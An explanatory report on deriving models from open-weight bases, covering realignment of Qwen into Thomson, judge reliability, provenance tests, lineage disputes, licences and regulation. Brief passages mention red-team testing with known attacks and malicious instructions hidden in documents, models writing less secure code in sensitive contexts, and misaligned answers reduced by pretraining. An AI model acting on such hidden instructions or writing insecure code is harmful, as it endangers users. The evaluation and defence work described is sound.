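Reinforcement learning also used the constitution. Human experts collected contested issues from more than 100 countries, and software turned them into detailed policies and difficult questions. For example, when the model is asked about Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, the reward penalises it for refusing just because the subject is politically sensitive, and also for arguing for one side. This is a better target than simply encouraging answers, and it may explain why neutrality continued to improve after realignment.

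The team used Promptfoo both to generate these training questions and to run its adversarial tests. The tests used different questions and policies, so the team did not train Thomson on the test questions. Thomson could still have learned to handle Promptfoo's style of question better than the less predictable requests of real users.

### How far to trust the model judges

GLM-5.2 wrote about two-thirds of the basic prompts for adversarial testing and graded all the answers. It gave each answer a single verdict, and nobody checked the verdicts against human judgements. The difference between Qwen's 95.9 and Thomson's 93.4 is too large to be sampling error, but it could reflect the judge's bias towards certain wording. The fall to 78.8 is harder to explain that way, especially because the score also fell on the test with overruled cases, which a different judge model graded.

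Perspective Bench uses five judges, which helps only if they make different mistakes. If each judge were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 94 per cent of the time. If they all shared a political bias, the vote would not correct it.

Chen and colleagues describe another study, in which judge models graded legal answers. The correlation with expert opinion was 0.35 when a judge gave one overall score and 0.78 when it checked individual claims and requirements. Political and safety judgements may be harder to divide this way, but the result is a good reason to compare judges with people before relying on them.

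The adversarial prompts were also fixed in advance, so the test does not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the scores as proof that a model is safe in general.

### Properties that come from pretraining

Chen and colleagues expected Qwen's values to be cheap to change because they thought developers instil such values mainly during post-training. The large gains support this view, at least for the values Qwen expresses when answering political questions. But other properties come from pretraining and may be harder to change.

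In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological weapons. The models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text. This protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of existing post-training methods. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

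Pretraining can also influence a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining text described AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened the effect but did not eliminate it.

A developer could therefore inherit durable safeguards from a carefully pretrained model, or durable flaws from another. Chen and colleagues play down the risk of inherited flaws, arguing that the makers of open-weight models have little reason to make harmless properties hard to change. But if a maker removes politically sensitive documents before pretraining, the resulting gaps may persist even if nobody intended them to.

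*Deep Ignorance* also suggests that it is easier to supply missing knowledge in a model's prompt than to train the model on it. A search tool can add missing historical facts to the prompt. A large midtraining run can teach many of them, and Thomson's used more than 600 times as many tokens as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*. But DPO on a few thousand political answers may teach a model to sound balanced about events it knows little about.

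It is harder to tell whether a learned association has been removed. Snowdon gives more balanced answers to political questions, but the published tests don't include coding tasks with politically sensitive context, like those in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code. A correction in conversation may not carry over to such tasks. A developer who can't remove an important flaw may do better to start from a different model.

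### Tests to rerun after each stage

A developer should run the same tests on the starting model and after every stage, including any edit or merge. They should compare each result with the starting model's as well as the previous stage's. Otherwise, five stages that each lower the score by one point could all pass a two-point limit, even though the model loses five points overall.

The set should include harmful requests in plain wording, the same requests with known attacks applied, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without the last group, a model that refuses everything would score well. Snowdon's results show that separate scores for each group are more useful than an average.

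When testing values, developers should ask the same political questions in every language the product supports and score evasion separately from bias and factual errors. They should also test ordinary work, such as programming tasks, that includes sensitive names. A specialist model needs examples of improper requests its users might make, such as those involving overruled cases. After any stage that changes how the model uses tools, developers should repeat the tests for malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages.

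Detecting small changes in safety requires large test sets. An evaluation needs nearly 1,900 independent prompts for each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in unsafe responses from 4 to 6 per cent. People should grade a random sample of the answers and every answer on which the judge's verdict changed between stages.

Before release, testers should also attack the model with methods that adapt to its responses. They should test the exact version that customers will receive, because developers often reduce the precision of the weights to save memory. Chen and colleagues found that lower precision barely affected task performance, but it could still affect refusals.

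## Finding out which model another was built from

A buyer who knows where a model's weights came from can decide which inherited flaws to test for, but developers don't always disclose this. Outsiders learned about Composer 2's starting model from a leaked identifier. Investigators can't count on such leaks, so researchers have developed statistical tests of a model's origin. The strongest tests compare the weights of two models directly. If a company keeps its model on its own servers, investigators have only the outputs, and the best test for that situation requires knowing the order of the original model's training data, which few developers publish.

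### Comparing two sets of weights

Pretraining normally starts from random weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) therefore define two models as unrelated if they began from independent random weights, and use this as their null hypothesis.

The test relies on the order of the hidden units in a model's feed-forward blocks. Each block has thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output. Unit 5 in one model would therefore resemble unit 5 in an unrelated model only by chance. But further training doesn't reorder the units, so unit 5 in a derived model usually still resembles unit 5 in the original.

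In the simplest version, Zhu and colleagues measure the distance between the two models' weights. They then shuffle the units of one model 99 times, measuring the distance again after each shuffle. If k of the shuffled copies are at least as close as the original, the p-value is:

p = (1 + k) / (99 + 1)

If the models are unrelated, the original order is one of 100 equally likely orders, so it will be the closest about 1 per cent of the time. Getting a p-value below 0.01 with this version requires more shuffles, and so more computation.

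A stronger version pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If a layer has h units, and unit i is paired with unit m(i), the rank correlation is:

r = 1 − 6 Σ (m(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

The statistic r equals 1 if every unit pairs with its counterpart and is close to 0 if the pairing is random. If only the last two of five units are swapped, r is 0.9. Zhu and colleagues convert r into a p-value for each layer and then combine the p-values across layers.

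A p-value of 0.01 means that two unrelated models would look at least this similar 1 per cent of the time. It does not mean there is a 99 per cent chance that one model came from the other. An investigator who tests 100 unrelated pairs should expect about one such result.

The table shows some of the results for models compared with Llama 2 7B. The last column compares their outputs on a logarithmic scale, where a lower number means greater similarity.

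| Model | Built from Llama 2? | p-value from weights | Difference in outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | No | 0.60 | −11.10 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | −10.69 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | No | 0.36 | −8.38 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | practically 0 | −10.87 |
| Code Llama | Yes | practically 0 | −10.62 |
| Llemma | Yes | practically 0 | −10.24 |

Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Llemma was still obviously related to Llama 2 after further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5 per cent as many as Llama 2 was trained on. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2 70B.

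### Reordered, pruned and retrained models

This test fails if someone shuffles the units after training to hide where the model came from. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test for such cases. In most recent models, each hidden unit multiplies two numbers, each computed with its own weights. Anyone who shuffles the units must reorder both sets of weights in the same way, or the output will change. The test matches the units of one model to those of the other twice, first using one number and then the other, and checks whether the two matchings agree. If the models are related, the matchings should agree whatever order the units are in.

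The results are no longer mathematically guaranteed to be exact p-values, but they behaved like p-values in practice. They were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1 for the 141 unrelated pairs and were practically zero for all the related pairs.

The second test also works on pruned models. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers the smaller model's layers came from. Zhu and colleagues counted two layers as a match if the p-value was below 0.0001. At that threshold, the probability of any false match among the 896 possible pairs of layers was less than one in ten.

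Retraining parts of a model did not hide its origin either. Zhu and colleagues replaced Vicuna 1.5's feed-forward blocks, one at a time, with wider blocks trained from random weights to imitate the originals. The test still detected the link to Llama 2, even when applied to the replacement block. But the rest of the model was unchanged each time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every block were replaced.

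Merging should not hide a model's origin if all the merged checkpoints share a starting model, as Thomson's did, because averaging keeps the units in the same order. The origin would be harder to trace if the merge included heavily disguised weights.

Other tests need less computing power. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare one pair of matrices at a time to work out which weights correspond, without running either model. Zeng et al. (2026), in *AWM*, correctly classified 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models, including models that had gone through six kinds of later training. Their calculation takes less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

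Zero false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. At that rate, comparing a suspect model with 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 30 false matches. A match from such a search is a good reason to investigate further, but not enough to justify an accusation.

These tests also can't establish the direction of descent. A low p-value may mean that model A came from model B, that B came from A, or that both came from a third model. Release dates often help, though a company may have trained a model long before publishing it. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tries to establish the direction within a family of models by comparing how their weights changed.

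A developer who trained a model from scratch could use its original random weights as evidence. *SeedPrints* reports that these weights give the model small, reproducible biases in its predictions even before training, and that the biases remain detectable throughout training.

### Testing a model through its outputs

Comparing a hosted model's answers with the suspected original's answers to the same questions can be misleading, because models trained on similar data tend to give similar answers. In the table above, the outputs of Llama 1 and Amber were closer to Llama 2's than Code Llama's were, although of the three only Code Llama was built from Llama 2.

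A similarity score therefore needs a baseline from other models. *TokenPrint* (2026) calibrates its scores on 32 open-weight models from nine developer families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. It is unclear how well this calibration would carry over to a model the size of Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. The baseline should also include close relatives of the suspected parent, because a test may show that the parent was a Qwen model without showing which one. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) includes such relatives among the 19 candidate parents for its 22 derived models.

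Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, look instead for traces of the order in which the original model saw its training data. A model tends to remember text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and some of this pattern survives further training. The original developer gives the suspect model a sample of the training examples, and records the probability that it assigns to each one. The test statistic is the rank correlation between two lists:

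log(p_suspect(x_i) / p_reference(x_i)) and t_i

Here x_i is a training example and t_i is its position in the training order. Dividing by the probability from an unrelated reference model adjusts for some texts being easier to predict than others. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation with the order, even if it was trained on the same documents, which is a major advantage over comparing answers.

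The correlation is small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. A correlation of 0.01 is only about one standard error from zero with 10,000 examples, but about ten standard errors away with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. They used 100,000 tokens of queries for some Pythia models and 5 million for OLMo models. For all but six models, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower. Three of the exceptions were small models that later training had damaged badly, raising their loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6. The test also worked on models made by averaging several fine-tuned checkpoints.

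The test can still work after very long retraining if the developer uses enough queries. For one OLMo model that had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the data used in the test, 256 million tokens of queries still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴.

The main obstacle is access to the training order. Moonshot could use this test on a suspected derivative of Kimi, but an outside investigator could not, because Moonshot doesn't publish its training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of just a subset, such as the Wikipedia articles. Access to the suspect model can also be a problem. If its probabilities aren't published, the test can estimate them from the model's responses, but a coding product like Cursor's may not let customers submit raw text for the model to continue.

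If an investigator has only text that someone else generated, the evidence is much weaker. One method counts the eight-token sequences that the text shares with each part of the training data, then checks whether later parts have more matches. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested it on Pythia 6.9B, using the first 100,000 steps of training data. The table shows the median p-values after different amounts of further training.

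| Further training | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 30,000 steps | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 43,000 steps | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

Even without further training, the method needs more text than most investigators could collect from one user.

A second method needs far less text from the suspect model but much more computing. The original model's developer repeats the last part of pretraining with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspect model's text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained copies. With very small models, 320 tokens of text were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But the method stopped working when the suspect model had been fine-tuned on even 1 per cent as many documents as were used in pretraining, so it is of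 little use against a developer who has done a large midtraining run.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

The first dispute shows why an unusual similarity between two models is not enough without a good baseline. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Within days, a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had made the model by converting Alibaba's dense Qwen2.5-14B into a mixture of experts and training it further.

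In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices at each layer. The resulting four curves per model show how the spread of the weights changes from the first layer to the last. The correlations between the Pangu and Qwen curves were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs in their comparison of 12 models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

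Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. It said it had not built Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that Huawei acknowledged referring to other open-source code, in line with the relevant standards. A developer can reuse code and still train the weights from scratch. The Decoder reports that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy remained.

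The similarity, though striking, is weak evidence of copying. A standard deviation reduces millions of weights to one number and discards information about which unit is which. The curves also tend to change gradually from layer to layer, so neighbouring layers are not independent evidence. The baseline correlation is well above zero. Other models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

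Yoon and colleagues checked their method on several known derivatives, including a mixture of experts that Alibaba had built from a dense Qwen model. The curves stayed similar, so the method can recognise related models. But the accusation that Huawei copied Qwen depends on how often unrelated models look this similar, and 12 models are too few to establish that. Yoon and colleagues also cite Pangu as evidence that the fingerprint survives training on 13 trillion tokens, which assumes that the accusation is true.

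A later comparison, *Who Built This Model?* (2026), gives more reason for doubt. It reports scores of at least 0.996 for known Qwen derivatives after supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning. For models with independent origins, two of the methods it examined gave scores near zero, but one labelled PDF gave high scores. PDF is probably Yoon and colleagues' parameter distribution fingerprinting. If so, unrelated models can show the kind of similarity on which the accusation rested.

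None of this proves that Huawei trained Pangu from scratch. Both sets of weights are public, so a test that matches individual weights or units would be much better evidence for either side.

### Upstage's Solar Open and GLM

The second dispute, over Solar Open, has a clearer answer. The South Korean company Upstage released the 102-billion-parameter model as part of a government project to develop independent AI models. Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source* reports that Upstage described it as built from scratch, which mattered under the project's rules. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived it from Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air.

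According to KoreaTechDesk, Ko's evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8 per cent between the two models' LayerNorm weights. These weights scale the numbers that pass between the blocks of a network. They usually start at 1 and often stay positive and fairly close together, so the cosine is high even when the values are unrelated. For example, the vectors (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one rises and the other falls. Subtracting each vector's average before comparing them gives the ordinary correlation, which here is −1.

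Sionic AI later made this correction itself. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* also compares both models with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to either, and with INTELLECT-3.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

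The Phi figures appear to come from the most similar layers, while 0.95 is an average across layers. Solar Open and GLM also reached 0.99 in their most similar layer, so unrelated models would have shown the same similarity that prompted the accusation. Their average cosine similarity was barely higher for layers in the same position (0.950) than for layers in different positions (0.940), whereas a derived model should show a much larger difference.

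The correction removes the evidence for copying but does not fully prove that Upstage's model is independent. LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002 per cent of the model, and someone could lower the correlation by reordering the network's internal dimensions. There is no sign that Upstage did this. Sionic AI recommends more robust tests for models in general.

Upstage responded with a public verification meeting in Seoul. Digital Today reports that the company acknowledged using parts of an open-source codebase in the software that runs Solar Open, and had corrected the licence notice. As with Pangu, shared code did not show that the models shared weights. The dispute ended within days, and the science minister thanked the heads of both companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy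 ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention* reports industry calls for a scientific verification system.

Sionic AI could have checked its accusation before publication by running the same calculation on a few unrelated models. INTELLECT-3 was a useful positive control, but Sionic AI treats it as a direct descendant of GLM-4.5-Air, when the two are closer to siblings because they share a base model. The near-perfect correlation doesn't distinguish between these relationships.

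### Descent through data

A model can also depend on another without sharing any of its weights. Thinking Machines trained Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, from scratch on 45 trillion tokens, but began its post-training with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. Most of the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, which used more than 30 million rollouts.

Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) places the use of Kimi's data in the final training phase. This is right if the phase means all of post-training, but the synthetic data was used at the start of it. Thinking Machines says this step used only a small fraction of the compute. That does not show how much the step influenced the model, since a short round of examples can set the answer format and reasoning style from which reinforcement learning begins.

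A weight test should classify Inkling and Kimi K2.5 as independent. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, however much one learned from the other through distillation. That classification is correct for weights, but a buyer may also want to know which model's answers a model learned to imitate. For example, DeepSeek's Llama model wrote insecure code in much the same contexts as R1, even though its weights came from Meta.

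Output tests can't reliably fill this gap. If Inkling's answers resembled Kimi's, the cause could be the synthetic data, similar web text or similar training methods. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and averaged models but not students trained on another model's answers, so it is unclear whether a teacher's training order would leave a detectable trace in its student. For now, the best evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs is the developer's own account, supported where possible by saved prompts, outputs and records of which model produced them.

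### What lineage records miss

Public registries such as Hugging Face host model weights along with a model card, a page where the developer describes the model. These cards often leave out part of a model's history. Thinking Machines' card for Inkling lists public data, data acquired from third parties and data that was "synthetically generated or augmented". It includes Kimi K2.5 in the benchmark table but doesn't name it as a source of training data, as the company's announcement does.

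A record of the parent model can also be too vague. *Beyond QA Matching* checked 22 documented parent links against public evidence. All had some support, but only 15 received the highest of three grades. The study also did not record which revision of each model it downloaded. A registry page can keep the same name while its files change, so a model's name alone does not identify the exact weights.

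Repositories with different names may contain the same model. *Witness Overlap* found almost identical weight changes, with similarity scores of at least 0.9999, in three separately named repositories that were all described as preference-trained versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B. They may be copies of one training run, and counting them as three independent results would overstate the evidence for that training method.

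Developers' documentation can also be wrong. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8B-deduped was trained on a version of the training data without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its outputs instead matched the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Researchers had commonly used this model to study how training data affects learning, so the mistake could have affected their conclusions.

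A more useful lineage record would identify the exact starting checkpoint by a cryptographic hash (a short code calculated from its files) and list any structural changes and merges. It would also name the models that generated training data and the stage at which the developer used that data. Investigators could test the weights to check the stated parent, and auditors with access to the training files could check the data sources, which weight tests can't detect.

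## Licences, disclosure and legal duties

A developer that builds on published weights must follow the weights' licence and may have legal duties wherever it offers the new model. Neither the licence nor these duties necessarily require the developer to tell customers where the weights came from.

### How Composer 2's starting model became public

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer who posts as Fynn worked out the connection within hours by sending Cursor's traffic through a local proxy, a program that relays requests and lets its owner read them. Fynn found a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for Composer 1.5, and quickly blocked it for Composer 2 as well.

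Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". This was right about the starting model but left out Cursor's midtraining, which the identifier did not show. An identifier is only a label, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of weights, but Lee Robinson of Cursor acknowledged the connection to Kimi within hours. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said the company should have named Kimi in its announcement.

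Moonshot responded on 20 March in a statement reproduced in Willison (2026). The company congratulated Cursor and said that it was proud Kimi had provided the foundation, and that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI's hosted platform "as part of an authorized commercial partnership".

The statement establishes that Cursor had permission to use the model, but doesn't mention attribution. Kimi K2.5's standard licence requires the largest commercial products to display the model's name, and VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met this requirement at first. The requirement starts at $20 million in monthly revenue, and Cursor had announced annualised revenue of more than $1 billion in November 2025, or about $83 million a month. But Moonshot could have agreed different terms with its partners, and it publicly supported Cursor. There is therefore no good evidence of a breach, though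 customers had reason to feel misled.

VentureBeat suggests two motives Cursor may have had for not naming the base model. Investors valued Cursor at nearly $30 billion partly as an AI research company, and some government and business customers are wary of Chinese technology. Both motives are plausible, but Cursor called the omission a mistake and promised to name the base model next time.

### What the licences require

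Developers can download the weights of an open-weight model, but that doesn't mean they may use them however they like. The table shows the main conditions for a company that wants to sell a derived model.

| Starting model | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Modified MIT | Display "Kimi K2.5" prominently in the user interface if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
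| Qwen3.5-397B | Apache 2.0 | Include the licence and existing notices with any copies, and mark changed files |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MIT | Include the copyright and licence notice with any copies |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta's own licence | Display "Built with Llama", begin the name of a distributed derived model with "Llama", and follow Meta's use policy |

The Apache and MIT conditions apply mainly when a company gives someone else a copy of the model, so a company that keeps its derived model on its own servers and sells access may never have to show customers a notice. Thomson Reuters named Qwen as its starting model, but Qwen's licence would not have required it to tell customers of a hosted service. Kimi's licence has an extra condition for large products that applies to the user interface as well as to copies of the weights, so it also covers hosted services.

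Meta's licence is the most restrictive of the four. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.1 came out need separate permission from Meta. The naming rule explains names such as Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B. Meta did not license some later models that can process images, including Llama 4, to companies based in the European Union. DeepSeek's terms for R1 are much looser and expressly allow developers to train other models on its outputs.

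A developer also has to check the licence for the exact version, because a company can use different licences for different models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so Kimi K3 may not have the same terms as Kimi K2.5. New terms for later versions do not normally stop a developer from using weights it has already downloaded, but they can make the next upgrade more expensive.

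Merging and distillation can add further conditions. A developer that combines checkpoints with different licences has to comply with every licence. If it trains on a hosted model's answers, the host's terms of service may forbid using those answers to build a competing model, even when the starting model's licence allows almost anything.

### The House investigation

Composer 2 became one of three case studies in a congressional investigation. In April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor. The letters asked how the companies had chosen Chinese models and what contact they'd had with the developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In the letter to Airbnb, the two chairmen argued that American companies using these models were "importing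 an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement.

The committees added DoorDash in July and published their findings on 20 November. House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes an inquiry into where the models came from, how companies acquire them, and whether American developers offer a good alternative. The committees reached five main conclusions:

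- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.
- China promotes open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent on its technology.
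- The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading public repository over the preceding year. Downloads are only a rough guide to adoption, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, or download it repeatedly for tests. Spending is no better a measure, since Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

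In its answers, Airbnb says it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the committees accept that American hosting substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Airbnb also told CNBC, in a statement quoted by the website Enterprise DNA, that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". It is not clear whether the company was counting requests, spending or models.

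DoorDash said it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. That threshold is low for a large company, so the count measures how many model families DoorDash tried seriously rather than how much it depends on them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

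Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". The committees gave no decision or timetable, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026). Cursor, SpaceX and DoorDash did not respond to CNBC's request for comment on the findings, and Airbnb declined to comment.

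The two Republican chairmen made 12 recommendations, which are not law. They want an American programme to build open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and a standard for recording where a model came from. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Federal systems and contractors would have to avoid Chinese models, with a narrow waiver process. Operators of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure would also have to avoid them. Bot Mutiny read roughly the first 20 of the 50 pages and found no allegation there that any of the three companies had broken the law.

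The main argument for acting early is a comparison with Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the two companies' equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models will be harder to remove because developers can rename them and build them into other products. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the warning. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), he said that companies would ignore security to reduce their initial costs.

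The comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash's answers suggest that many models are much easier to replace than equipment on a cell tower, and a downloaded model keeps working without its developer's help. But a derived model such as Composer 2 would be harder to replace, because Cursor would have to repeat much of its training on another starting model, and the result might not be as good.

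*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who called the July letter politically driven and warned that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is reasonable, although the newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models. The committees themselves found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative, so a ban before one exists would make some products more expensive or worse.

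The recommendations also need a clear definition of a Chinese model. Thomson began as Qwen, but a company outside China changed its values and trained it extensively. It would fall under a rule based on ancestry but not one based on who released the model. The evidence on inherited security flaws isn't enough to choose between these rules, because it comes mostly from original models.

### South Korea's from-scratch rule

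South Korea chose a rule based on ancestry for its project to develop independent AI models, where Upstage had to defend Solar Open. The science ministry required participants to train their models from scratch. When it announced the first evaluation results in January 2026, it explained that teams could use open-source software but had to initialise the weights themselves before training.

The ministry applied this rule to Naver Cloud, part of South Korea's largest internet company. Naver's model read images with a vision encoder whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Naver acknowledged this, but said the core language model was its own and it had used a proven encoder for compatibility. Naver's overall score was high enough to advance, but the ministry removed it from the project for failing the independence requirement. The ministry eliminated a second team, NC AI, because of its score.

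Naver's technical argument was reasonable, since an encoder is a separate part that a developer can replace, and it usually has far fewer parameters than the language model. But the ministry was funding domestic capability, and an imported encoder left Naver dependent on another company for part of that capability. A strict rule is also easier to apply than one that requires judging how much borrowing is acceptable.

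Composer 2 and Thomson would fail this test, no matter how much training their developers added. Inkling would probably pass if the ministry looked only at weights, even though Thinking Machines used synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. The rule covers only eligibility for support from one government project, so it does not stop Korean companies from building on foreign weights elsewhere.

### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

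The European Union instead asks how much computation the second developer added. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider too. The main criterion is:

C_mod > C_orig / 3

C_mod is the computation used to modify the model, and C_orig is the computation used to train the original. The Commission calls this an indicative criterion, so it does not automatically decide every case.

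If the modifier can't be expected to know C_orig and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a fixed limit instead. The limit is one third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original is a model with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²².

Composer 2 exceeds the main criterion. If Robinson is right that only a quarter of its compute was spent on the base model, Cursor's own training used nine times the criterion's limit.

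A modifier that becomes a provider must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These duties cover only the modification, so Cursor would not have to document data that only Moonshot has seen. But the Commission's template for the public summary has an entry for the earlier models that the new one depends on, so a company in Cursor's position would have to name its starting model if it offered the derived model in the EU.

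Under the Act, the Commission could enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026. Thomson's technical report, published that summer, still uses the formulas in the 2025 guidelines, but a company should check the current version of the guidelines before relying on a calculation.

### Applying the rule to Thomson

Chen and colleagues report that the larger Thomson model took 4.6 × 10²³ operations and the smaller one 1.6 × 10²³. They compare these figures only with 10²⁵, the level above which the Act presumes systemic risk. Both are far below that level, but this does not determine whether Thomson Reuters counts as the provider of a modified model.

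To answer that, the company needs an estimate for Qwen. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 on at least 35 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for the two later models, the rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives these results:

| | Larger Thomson | Smaller Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 17 billion | about 3 billion |
| Estimated compute for the original | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²³ |
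| One third of the original | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| Reported compute for Thomson | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Thomson as a share of the original | 13% | 26% |

On these assumptions, neither model makes Thomson Reuters a provider under the main criterion. The larger model would meet the criterion only if Alibaba had trained the original on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens, which is unlikely. The smaller model is closer to the threshold and would meet the criterion if Alibaba had trained its original on fewer than about 27 trillion tokens.

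If Thomson Reuters couldn't estimate Qwen's compute, and Qwen were not a model with systemic risk, a fixed limit of 3.3 × 10²² would apply. The result would then be the opposite, because the reported figure is about 14 times that limit for the larger Thomson and about 5 times for the smaller one. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to find a defensible estimate of their starting model's compute. If the original developer doesn't disclose how the model was trained, everyone who builds on it can face additional duties as a result.

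### Why Thomson's midtraining figure looks too high

The reported figures may also be wrong. More than half of the larger model's total comes from midtraining, for which Chen and colleagues give 2.5 × 10²³ operations. They use the hardware formula from the guidelines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the share of that speed the chips achieved. For midtraining, N was 128, L was 1,021,968 seconds, H was 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and U was 85 per cent.

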